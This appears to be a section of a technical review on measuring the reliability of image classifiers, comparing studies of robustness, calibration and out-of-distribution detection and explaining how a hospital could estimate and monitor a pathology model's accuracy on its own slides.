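| Test accuracy | Share of correct labels on 1,024 held-out images. For Camelyon17 they rescaled it so that 70% became 0 and 100% became 1. |
| Shift robustness | Shifted accuracy divided by test accuracy, averaged over two real shifts and one set of mild artificial corruptions |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on 128 images altered by an attacker, divided by test accuracy |
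| Calibration | 1 − ECE/0.5, with the ECE averaged over familiar images and the three shifts |
| OOD detection | AUROC, averaged over four detectors |

The attacker could change each colour value by at most 3/255, or about 1% of its range. The unfamiliar images came from the other two tasks, from a collection of microscope images of cells, and from random noise.

The average of the five scores is the holistic reliability score:

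$$s_{\text{HR}} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(s_{\text{ID}} + s_{\text{DS}} + s_{\text{ADV}} + s_{\text{CAL}} + s_{\text{OOD}}\right)$$

Suppose a model scores 0.80 for test accuracy, 0.82 for shift robustness, 0.10 for adversarial robustness, 0.80 for calibration and 0.90 for OOD detection. Its average is 0.68. A second model with the same accuracy, shift robustness and calibration, but 0.50 for both adversarial robustness and OOD detection, has the same average. For a hospital where nobody is likely to tamper with slides, the second model is much worse, because an OOD detection score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. Corso and colleagues say that the application should determine the weights, but they used equal weights throughout.

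Corso and colleagues averaged over several shifts because a model's test accuracy predicted its accuracy under a shift better than its accuracy under another shift did. The same was true of calibration. Wenzel and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on another shifted dataset was the best predictor. Corso and colleagues had only three shifts per task, one of them artificial, so their result is weaker evidence about how two real shifts compare.

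### Correlations within each training strategy

Corso and colleagues tested whether the scores were related for reasons other than the choice of training strategy. They sorted the models into seven groups: ordinary training, augmentation, adversarial training, ensembles, fine-tuning of pre-trained networks, special loss functions and training with unlabelled images. They subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, pooled the groups and computed the correlation between every pair of scores on each task.

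Most $R^2$ values were below 0.2. The main exception was a positive correlation between shift robustness and calibration on all three tasks, which was strongest among the fine-tuned models. Test accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative correlation. On FMoW, OOD detection was correlated with several other scores, and on Camelyon17, test accuracy was related to calibration.

Corso and colleagues take these results as evidence of underspecification, but they go too far in concluding that selecting a model for one score leaves the others unconstrained. An $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.45. If two scores are normally distributed and have that correlation, the better of two models on one score has about a 65% chance of being better on the other, so the scores are related, but too weakly for one to replace a test of the other.

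The way the researchers calculated the scores also affects the correlations. If every model's shifted accuracy were exactly 80% of its test accuracy, the two accuracies would be perfectly correlated. But shift robustness, which is shifted accuracy divided by test accuracy, would be 0.8 for every model and so couldn't be correlated with anything. The low $R^2$ between test accuracy and shift robustness is therefore compatible with accuracy on the line. Corso and colleagues did see a linear trend on iWildCam and FMoW when they plotted the accuracies themselves. Dividing by test accuracy may also have produced part of the negative correlation with adversarial robustness.

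The link between shift robustness and calibration may also come partly from how the calibration score is calculated, because three of its four ECEs come from shifted images. Suppose two models have 90% test accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on every set of images. One keeps 70% of its accuracy under each shift and the other keeps 90%. If both are perfectly calibrated on familiar images and overconfident on the shifted ones, their calibration scores are 0.60 and 0.87. Their average confidence is the same, so the second model scores higher only because it loses less accuracy.

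Small samples probably weakened other correlations. If a model labels 30% of the attacked images correctly, an estimate of its accuracy from 128 of them has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Subtracting the group averages removes any effect that changing strategy has on several scores at once, so these correlations are of little use to a developer who is still choosing a strategy. The groups are also broad. The fine-tuned group, for example, includes convolutional networks and transformers of several sizes, so its correlations may still reflect differences between architectures.

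The OOD scores also come from images, such as satellite images and random noise, that have little in common with a camera-trap photograph of a deer. A model could detect these images well and still fail to notice an unknown species. The low correlations with OOD detection therefore don't show how accuracy relates to recognising tumour type C. The study also doesn't include any results from models in use.

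### Training strategies that change several scores

The averages that Corso and colleagues removed for the correlations appear in their comparison of strategies, where several scores did rise together.

| Strategy | Main effect on the five scores | Gain in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Calibration improved, though less on Camelyon17; the others barely changed | From calibration alone |
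| Adversarial training | Adversarial robustness rose sharply on iWildCam and FMoW; test accuracy tended to fall slightly | Some |
| Augmentation (RandAugment or AugMix) | Every score except test accuracy improved, calibration most | About 0.08 |
| Ensembles of up to five models | Every score except OOD detection improved | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning a large pre-trained network | Shift robustness, calibration and OOD detection improved; adversarial robustness fell on Camelyon17 | About 0.08 |
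| Loss functions that use subgroup information | Calibration improved slightly on iWildCam | None |
| Unlabelled images from the same task | Shift robustness or calibration improved, depending on the task | Varied by task |

The gains are averages over the three tasks and are hard to interpret without knowing which scores changed. A gain of 0.08 could come from a fall of 0.20 in average ECE with no other change, or from a rise in test accuracy of 40 percentage points on iWildCam or 12 points on Camelyon17, where the researchers rescaled accuracy. Since augmentation helped calibration most, a user who ignores the model's confidence would benefit much less than the average suggests.

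The gains are also differences between the best model trained with each strategy and the best ordinary model, which favours strategies with more models. Suppose models from two strategies have average scores that follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of five models would typically be 0.06 above the mean, and the best of 50 would be 0.11 above it. The larger group would appear better by 0.05, more than half the reported gain from augmentation. The fine-tuned group covered many architectures and pre-training methods, each with at least three choices of settings, whereas the WILDS researchers trained only three to ten copies per method.

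Corso and colleagues built each ensemble by adding up the models' logits, using weights fitted on held-out familiar images. For a given ensemble size, they drew 50 random ensembles and kept the one with the lowest loss on those images. Fitting a weight to a single model's logits is the same as temperature scaling, so some of the improvement in calibration comes from fitting the weights rather than from combining models. Comparing the ensembles with temperature-scaled single models would be fairer. On FMoW, most scores kept rising as the researchers added models, but on Camelyon17, ensembles of five did worse than smaller ones.

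Fine-tuning improved several scores even when the pre-training used only labelled ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuned tumour classifiers had better shift robustness, calibration and OOD detection than ordinary ones, but were easier for an attacker to fool. This loss of adversarial robustness shows why a developer should look at each score separately. Networks pre-trained by filling in hidden parts of images had the most consistent shift robustness on iWildCam. Larger networks did slightly better on iWildCam and FMoW but worse on Camelyon17.

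CSET funded this research, but its summary differs from the paper on how well some strategies work. The summary says augmentation brought no clear improvement in calibration, while the paper reports that augmentation improved calibration more than any other measure. The summary may be describing typical models and the paper the best ones, though neither explains the difference. CSET also calls pre-training the most promising approach and reports that pre-training on images paired with text worked best. In the paper, ensembles had a larger average gain than fine-tuning, and no pre-training method was clearly best on every score.

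CSET advises regulators to decide which abilities matter for each use rather than rely on a single test of reliability, because a model can adapt well to a new environment and still be easy to attack. It also suggests that developers might combine changes that each improve one score. The temperature scaling results support this for calibration, but the study didn't test most combinations, and two changes that work separately may interfere with each other.

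### Nine qualities of ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 326 existing ImageNet models on nine qualities. Five cover similar ground to the scores above: accuracy, calibration error, and accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and on images in other styles, with the last three divided by test accuracy. The other four are:

- Class balance, which is higher when accuracy and average confidence vary less from class to class.
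- Object focus, which is 1 minus the loss of accuracy when the researchers replace an image's background with one from another class.
- Shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin.
- The number of parameters, as a rough measure of computing cost.

They left out OOD detection because the result depends on the detector as well as the network, and the best detector may differ from one network to another. Krumpl and colleagues later found such differences. Averaging over four detectors, as Corso and colleagues did, reduces the problem but may give a poor score to a network that works very well with one detector.

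Across the 326 models, accuracy was positively correlated with class balance, object focus, shape bias, adversarial robustness and accuracy on images in other styles. Object focus was strongly correlated with every quality except calibration error. Hesse and colleagues suggest that networks that rely less on the background may have learned more general features, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

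Part of the link between accuracy and class balance is arithmetic. If a model's average accuracy over equally common classes is $a$, the standard deviation of its class accuracies can't exceed $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. The limit is 0.43 at 76% accuracy, 0.32 at 88% and 0.10 at 99%. The standard deviation must therefore be small for a very accurate model, although the model may still fail on one rare class, such as an uncommon tumour.

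Calibration was the least connected quality. In their discussion, Hesse and colleagues list class balance, shape bias and accuracy on other styles as the only qualities significantly correlated with calibration error, but elsewhere in the paper they also report a significant negative correlation with accuracy. With 326 models, even a correlation of 0.11 has a p-value below 0.05, though it accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so a significant correlation could still be too weak to be useful.

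Unlike Corso and colleagues, they did not subtract the average of each training strategy. The positive correlations therefore include the effects of bigger networks, more training data and better training methods, all of which can raise several scores. The next table shows some of these effects for groups of broadly similar networks. Bold marks p-values below 0.05.

| Change | Under attack | Corrupted images | Other styles | Class balance |
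|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Pre-training without labels, then training the whole network | **0.16 → 0.24** | 0.67 → 0.73 | **0.58 → 0.73** | **0.79 → 0.81** |
| Pre-training without labels, then training only the last layer | **0.20 → 0.10** | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
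| Adversarial training | **0.12 → 0.52** | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| A recent recipe with 600 passes through the data | **0.12 → 0.47** | **0.50 → 0.06** | **0.52 → 0.31** | **0.78 → 0.75** |
| Vision-language models instead of ordinary classifiers | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | **0.56 → 1.00** | **0.79 → 0.90** |

Pre-training without labels improved the most qualities, provided the developers then trained the whole network. If they trained only the last layer, adversarial robustness halved. The effect of pre-training therefore depends partly on the training that follows it.

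A larger training set helped transformers more than convolutional networks, and the clearest gains were in accuracy and calibration. None of the effects in this table has a p-value below 0.05, though Hesse and colleagues call training set size a major driver of most qualities.

The results for the long training recipe should make a developer cautious about relying on a few scores. Test accuracy was about one point higher than with ordinary training, and calibration also seemed to improve, but relative accuracy on corrupted images fell from 0.50 to 0.06. Hesse and colleagues suspect overfitting to the original images. The drop is so large that someone should rule out a fault in the test before drawing a lesson from it, especially as two shorter versions of the recipe had almost the same result.

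Vision-language models had about the same accuracy on images in other styles as on ordinary photographs, but their calibration error was more than seven times that of the ordinary classifiers (0.0337 compared with 0.0044). The vision-language models were tested zero-shot, and their huge training sets probably included drawings and sketches. Dataset size may not fully explain their accuracy on images in other styles, because they did better on them than other models trained on similarly large datasets.

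### A combined score that depends on the choice of attack

Hesse and colleagues also combine their nine qualities into one number, the QUBA score. For each quality $i$, they measure how many standard deviations $\sigma_i$ a model's score $s_i$ lies above the average $\mu_i$ of their collection, then take a weighted average:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

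They reverse the sign for calibration error and the number of parameters, because lower values are better. The three kinds of robustness are each weighted 1/3, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the others 1. This method puts qualities with different ranges on a common scale, which the holistic reliability score does only roughly.

The ranking depended little on which models the researchers used to calculate the averages and standard deviations. They drew five random samples of 100 models and ranked all 326 models with the figures from each sample. The rank correlation between these rankings averaged 0.97. The best model, a transformer called EVA02-B/14, scored 1.08. ResNet-50, which many researchers still use as their standard network, ranked 214th.

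The ranking was much less stable when they changed how they measured adversarial robustness. With AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the average robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. Adversarially trained models then took the top five places. One of them scored 0.66 under AutoAttack, about 21 standard deviations above the average. Adversarial robustness makes up only 1/18 of the total weight, but this result alone adds about 1.15 to the model's QUBA score of 1.27. A model with 73% accuracy could therefore outrank EVA02-B/14, which has 88%.

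Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is poorly suited to their benchmark and point out that users can change the weights. But the problem could arise with any quality on which most models are nearly equal and a few are exceptional. A hospital would be safer rejecting any model that falls below a set minimum on any quality it needs, because a high score on one quality then couldn't make up for a failure on another.

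### Pre-training as a common cause

Tran and colleagues reported even closer relations among scores than Hesse and colleagues did. They built a family of vision transformers called ViT-Plex, in three sizes from about 22 million to 325 million parameters, and compared it with variants that lacked some of its components. They pre-trained the networks on up to four billion images, then tested them on tasks that included classification under shift, calibration, recognising new classes and learning from a few examples. Their reliability score is a normalised average of 139 metrics.

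Models that fitted the pre-training images better were more reliable by this measure. The correlation between the overall score and the training loss on JFT, the large web collection used for pre-training, was −0.98. A lower loss means a better fit. The table compares this loss with the loss on ImageNet, one of the datasets used for later training.

| Training loss on | Overall score | Robustness | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
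|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT (pre-training) | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet (later training) | −0.57 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

"Robustness" here covers performance on both familiar and shifted images. "Uncertainty" includes calibration, failure detection and OOD detection, and "adaptation" means learning from few labelled examples. A good fit to ImageNet was associated with better robustness but had almost no relation to uncertainty. This matters to a hospital that downloads a pre-trained network, because the hospital can measure how well the network fits its own slides but may never learn how well the network fitted the pre-training images.

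The loss on held-out pre-training images had an absolute correlation of 0.99 with the AUROC for recognising new classes, but it predicted calibration error and failure detection poorly. On CIFAR-10, the failure-detection AUROC was 93.6 for both smaller ViT-Plex models and 89.2 for the largest, although the largest did best on ImageNet.

Some of the high correlations probably come from the range of models, because a larger transformer with more pre-training data is likely to improve on most tasks. The result doesn't show that the scores would move together among networks of one size with the same pre-training. Many of the 139 metrics also depend on accuracy, so the overall score partly reflects it. For new classes, Tran and colleagues used the highest softmax probability as the familiarity score, so part of that correlation comes from more accurate models misclassifying fewer familiar images.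 The billions of web images used in pre-training may also have included some of the supposedly new classes.

Pre-training helped less when the new images were unlike the pre-training images. ViT-Plex had lower reliability scores on satellite photographs and on tissue slides of colorectal cancer than on ordinary photographs, and the number of training images didn't explain the difference. Good results on web images may therefore overstate how well the same network would perform in a pathology department.

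### Street scenes: better accuracy without better calibration

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, found that accuracy under shift could improve greatly without a matching improvement in calibration. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They compared older models based on ResNets with newer ones, most of them transformers. All had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of daytime photographs of European streets. The shifted images showed Indian roads, or streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

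They measured labelling quality by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the model and the correct labels agree on a class, divided by the total area that either assigns to that class, averaged over classes. Under the strongest shift, the mIoU error of the newer models was about twice the best model's error on familiar streets, compared with about three times for the ResNets. The ECE rose to about 40 times the best value on familiar streets for all the models, so the newer ones had no clear advantage on that measure. The factor of 40 may exaggerate the problem because the starting value is small. For example, an ECE of 0.005 would become 0.20.

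Two of the models that did best under the strongest shift, SETR and Segmenter, were not significantly better than the ResNet baseline on the familiar street images of Cityscapes. A developer who compared them only on Cityscapes would have missed their main advantage. The newer models did worse than the ResNet baseline at failure detection on Cityscapes, but better as the shift grew.

The study's "OOD detection" mostly meant telling Cityscapes street scenes apart from scenes with changed conditions. In this report, that counts as detecting a shift, because the models still had to label the same classes. The better a model labelled the images, the worse it was at detecting the shift, and a small ResNet-18 detected it best. Poor detection isn't necessarily a fault here, because a model that can still recognise cars in fog has good reason to stay confident, and its confidence then won't distinguish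 foggy scenes from clear ones.

Temperature scaling on Cityscapes improved calibration overall but left large errors under shift. A more flexible method uses a small extra network to choose a temperature for each pixel. De Jorge and colleagues found that this method could improve calibration under strong shifts and also failure detection, which ordinary temperature scaling hardly affects. Failure detection probably improves because different temperatures can change the order of the pixels' confidences.

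### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in which models they compare and in what they correlate.

| Study | Models | Measures | How they compared scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | 521 models for three practical tasks | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness, calibration, OOD detection | Correlation after subtracting each strategy's average | Most $R^2$ below 0.2; shift robustness and calibration linked on all three tasks |
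| Hesse and colleagues | 326 ImageNet models | Nine qualities, without OOD detection | Rank correlation across all models | Most qualities improve together, calibration largely apart |
| Tran and colleagues | Pre-trained transformers of three sizes, with variants | 139 vision metrics | Correlation with pre-training loss | Most tasks follow pre-training; calibration and failure detection do so much less |
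| De Jorge and colleagues | Older and newer segmentation models | Labelling quality, calibration, failure detection, shift detection | Comparison of model families under growing shift | Newer models label shifted scenes better but are not better calibrated |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Large differences in scale, data or training method tend to move several scores in the same direction, which is what Hesse and colleagues and Tran and colleagues mainly observed. Among models built with the same general strategy, the scores vary much more independently. A hospital comparing an old ResNet with a large pre-trained transformer can expect the transformer to be better on several measures, but a hospital comparing two fine-tuned transformers should test them on each measure it needs.

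Of these measures, calibration is the least safe for developers to infer from the others. Three of the four studies found it mostly unrelated to accuracy or pre-training performance. Corso and colleagues found a consistent link between calibration and shift robustness, but their calibration score was calculated partly on shifted images.

For OOD detection, the results range from weak correlations on two of Corso and colleagues' three tasks to 0.99 for Tran and colleagues. Much of this gap could come from differences in the unfamiliar images they used. Corso and colleagues used images from unrelated tasks, while Tran and colleagues used other collections of photographs and, in one case, retinal scans showing more severe disease than any in the training set. The retinal test is the closest to detecting tumour type C, but the 0.99 is an average that also includes much easier tests, such as telling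 photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers.

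## Estimating performance at the site of use

General lab scores do not reliably predict performance at a particular site, so a hospital needs evidence from its own slides. Unlabelled slides are easy to get because the new scanner produces them every day, and several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from them. Labelling takes a pathologist's time, but a few hundred labelled slides give a more dependable estimate.

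### Estimates from the model's confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new images, but the two can differ. In the earlier calibration example, average confidence on the new scanner's slides was 92% and accuracy was 82%, so the estimate would be 10 points too high.

Another method, difference of confidences, estimates accuracy on new images as test accuracy minus the drop in the model's average confidence between the familiar images and the new ones. The estimate is correct even if the model is overconfident, as long as it is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

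Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled familiar images that it was not trained on.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of these images with confidence above $t$ equals that accuracy.
3. Use the share of new images with confidence above $t$ as the estimate of shifted accuracy.

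In the ten familiar predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE, seven were right and seven had confidence above 0.65, so $t$ can be 0.65. Two of the seven above the threshold were wrong, and two of the three below it were right, so these errors cancel. In general,

$$P(\text{conf} > t) - \text{acc} = P(\text{wrong},\ \text{conf} > t) - P(\text{right},\ \text{conf} \le t)$$

ATC sets the threshold so that the right-hand side is zero on familiar images, and assumes that it stays zero on new ones. The method doesn't require a calibrated model.

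Suppose the same classifier has confidences of 0.95, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.41 on ten slides from the new scanner. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 67%. The average was 76% on the familiar slides, so difference of confidences subtracts nine points from the test accuracy of 70% and gives 61%. Five slides are above the threshold, so ATC gives 50%. Without labels, the hospital can't tell which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

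Garg and colleagues compared these methods on real networks. The table gives each estimate's average error, in percentage points, for one network design after temperature scaling. ATC here uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities rather than the highest probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
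| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| FMoW | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new subtypes of known classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes of known classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its error exceeded ten points when the new images showed subtypes that were not in the training data. A hospital could face the same problem if its patients have an unusual form of tumour type A.

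Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simple two-class problem where a shortcut becomes less reliable and the genuine feature stays the same. If the range of the genuine feature also shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

Confidence also doesn't show when a model is putting nearly every image in the same class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine it with dispersity, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. They claim reliable results only when the classes are at most moderately unbalanced. In a screening clinic where 95% of slides are healthy, an accurate model should put most slides in one class, so low dispersity there wouldn't be a sign of poor performance.

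### Estimates from agreement between models

The agreement between two models is the share of images they give the same label, correct or not. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when neural networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line on the probit scale. A hospital can therefore fit the line without labels for its new slides.

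Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 80% of familiar slides agree on 64% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of familiar slides agree on 77% of the new ones. These points lie on the invented line used earlier for accuracy, which predicts that a network with 95% test accuracy will be about 86% accurate on the new slides. Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version of this method that uses each network's agreement with the others on the new images and needs at least three networks.

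The method assumes that the accuracy and agreement lines match, which has been observed but not proven. On FMoW, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On CIFAR-10.2, they were 0.768 and 0.839, a statistically significant difference. The lines did not match for older methods such as random forests.

An advantage of this approach is that the hospital can partly check it. If the agreements don't follow a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On Camelyon17, the $R^2$ was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a user would have known to distrust the estimate. The average error there was 5.5 points, still less than half of ATC's 11.9. Baek and colleagues report errors of 2 points or less where the linear relationship holds, but their own results include an error of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2.

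A hospital that buys one commercial classifier may not have other networks to compare it with, but the manufacturer could supply copies saved at different stages of training. Estimates made with such copies were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

The check can miss an error that all the networks share. Two networks that rely entirely on the barcodes in the earlier example would agree on every slide at both hospitals, even though their accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

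### Which methods work on which shifts

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its label after a slight change to an image. COTT compares a model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the familiar data.

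| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Methods above 0.7 (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 4 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batch | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 6 |
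| iWildCam | Camera | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most methods ranked models well on corrupted small images, the test that earlier papers used most. They did much worse on data from new cameras, hospitals and patient groups. On Camelyon17, a hospital that chose a model by its agreement score would have tended to pick a worse one. A score based on the distance between predicted classes in a network's feature space did better, with correlations of 0.75 on Camelyon17 and 0.78 on CheXpert, but its correlation on a text dataset was −0.85.

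The CheXpert result for COTT occurs because the test group contains only women who are ill, so every image has the same correct label. The better a model is, the further its predictions move from the familiar mix of healthy and ill patients, and COTT treats that difference as a sign of error. The same problem could occur at a cancer centre that receives mostly tumour slides.

Shortcuts are another likely cause of the failures. Yu and colleagues tested the methods on one class at a time from PACS, a dataset of images in several artistic styles. This changed the mix of images without involving a strong shortcut, and the methods they tried still worked fairly well.

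Agreement can work where calibration fails because it uses only the networks' predicted labels, not their confidence. Larger logits can make a network overconfident without changing its predicted labels, so its agreement with other networks stays the same. An older theory, in which the disagreement between two copies of a network equals their error rate, requires calibration. Agreement-on-the-line requires only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between the familiar and the new images.

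The results on RxRx1 support this explanation. The networks' calibration error was much higher there than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked them better (0.98 compared with 0.93). ATC also did well on RxRx1, while difference of confidences, which depends more directly on the confidence values, had a correlation of −0.74. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that agreement doesn't necessarily rely on calibration, and a comparison of two datasets can't support a stronger claim.

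These correlations show how well the methods rank models, not how accurate their estimates are. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, that Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) report in *ALSA*. Their own method, also called ALSA, uses labelled familiar images to learn which combinations of logits tend to accompany right answers, then applies this to the new images. COT is COTT without the threshold.

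| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| MNIST-M (altered handwritten digits) | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 (objects from three image sources) | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

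ATC's estimate was off by less than one point on ImageNet-V2 and by more than 40 on Office-31. ALSA's errors varied less, but its designers ran the comparison, and other methods beat it on two of these five shifts. For a hospital, the range of errors matters more than the average error, because the hospital can't tell from an estimate of 90% whether it is off by one point or 40.

### Why no method can work for every shift

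Better methods can't remove this problem entirely, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different accuracies. Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new images can be determined only if the familiar data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between images and labels.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the only visible feature of a slide is whether it is dark, and a classifier labels every dark slide a tumour and every other slide healthy. In the lab, half the slides show tumours, and 90% of tumour slides and 30% of healthy slides are dark, so 60% of all slides are dark and the classifier is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 84% of slides are dark. The table gives three possible reasons for the increase.

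| What has changed at the new hospital | Tumour slides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours are more common, but each kind of slide looks the same as before | 90% | 88% |
| Dark slides are more common, but a dark slide is as likely as before to show a tumour | 65% | 77% |
| The scanner darkens slides, so all tumour slides and 68% of healthy slides are dark | 50% | 66% |

The classifier receives the same mix of images in all three cases and gives the same labels with the same confidences. Any method that uses only the images, labels and confidences must give the same estimate each time, so it must be wrong in at least two of the three cases. Outside knowledge could show which explanation is correct. For example, if the hospital knows that half its patients have tumours, it can rule out the first two.

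### How many labelled slides a hospital needs

Labelling a random sample avoids assumptions about the shift. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $e$, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

slides. For an accuracy near 85% and a margin of 3 points, this is $3.84 \times 0.1275 / 0.0009$, or about 545. The table shows how the number grows for more demanding questions. The last two rows give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

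| What the hospital wants to know | Slides to label |
|---|---|
| Accuracy near 85%, to within 5 points | 196 |
| Accuracy near 85%, to within 3 points | 545 |
| Accuracy near 85%, to within 1 point | 4,900 |
| Share of type B tumours found, near 85%, to within 10 points, if 2% of slides show type B | 2,450 |
| The same share, to within 3 points | 27,250 |
| Whether a model with 88% accuracy beats one with 85%, tested on separate slides | 2,030 per model |
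| The same comparison on the same slides, if exactly one model is right on 9% of them | 785 |

Rare classes need so many slides because only slides of that class count towards the estimate for it. A random sample of 545 would contain about 11 of type B. Even if the classifier labelled all 11 correctly, it could still be missing up to 24% of type B tumours (a one-sided 95% limit). The hospital could add known cases from its archive if they come from the same scanner and weren't selected for being easy to diagnose.

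Comparing two models on the same slides saves work because slides that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share $\psi$ of slides and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the hospital needs about $7.85\,\psi/\delta^2$ slides to detect the difference. With $\psi$ at 9%, a one-point difference requires about 7,100 slides, so a small local sample can't distinguish models that are nearly equal.

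All these figures assume independent images, but results for patches from the same slide are correlated. If $m$ patches come from each slide and the correlation between their results is $r$, the required number of images is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)r$. With 20 patches per slide and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the hospital would need about 3,650 patches from 183 slides instead of 545 independent images.

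Pathologists should also label the slides without seeing the model's answer, which could influence theirs. The slides have to be a random selection. If pathologists label only slides that the model flagged or staff found suspicious, they will learn little about the tumours that everyone missed.

### Monitoring after release

A good result in the first month may not last, because scanners age, laboratories change their stains and the mix of patients varies. Many monitoring systems look for drift, a change over time in the images or in the model's outputs. They compare a recent batch with a reference batch, for example on average colour or the share of slides the model labels as tumours, and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

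A drift alarm doesn't measure lost accuracy. In the dark-slide example, a monitor would raise the same alarm in all three cases, although accuracy rose from 80% to 88% in one and fell to 66% in another. Large batches also make trivial changes statistically significant. If the share of slides labelled as tumours rises from 20% to 21.5% between two batches of 10,000, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, but the model may be as accurate as before. A system that checks 20 independent statistics every week at the 5% level will raise one false alarm a week on average.

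Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. For example, if pathologists revise the definition of type A, the slides and the model's outputs stay the same, but some of the old labels become wrong.

An alarm is therefore a reason to label a new random sample. The hospital should also label some slides routinely, to catch changes that cause no alarm. If accuracy was 85% and falls to 75%, about 113 labelled slides give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The same chance of detecting a fall to 82% requires about 1,160. At 50 slides a week, the hospital would probably notice the larger drop within three weeks, but could need more than five months to notice the smaller one.

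### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life, once the duties for these systems apply. In the instructions for use, providers will have to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical threshold, and the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

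On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. According to Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025), the agency was interested in managing performance drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output", and set a deadline of 1 December 2025. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* also lists performance metrics and methods for monitoring devices after release among the topics. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is presented as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance, so it places no new duties on manufacturers.

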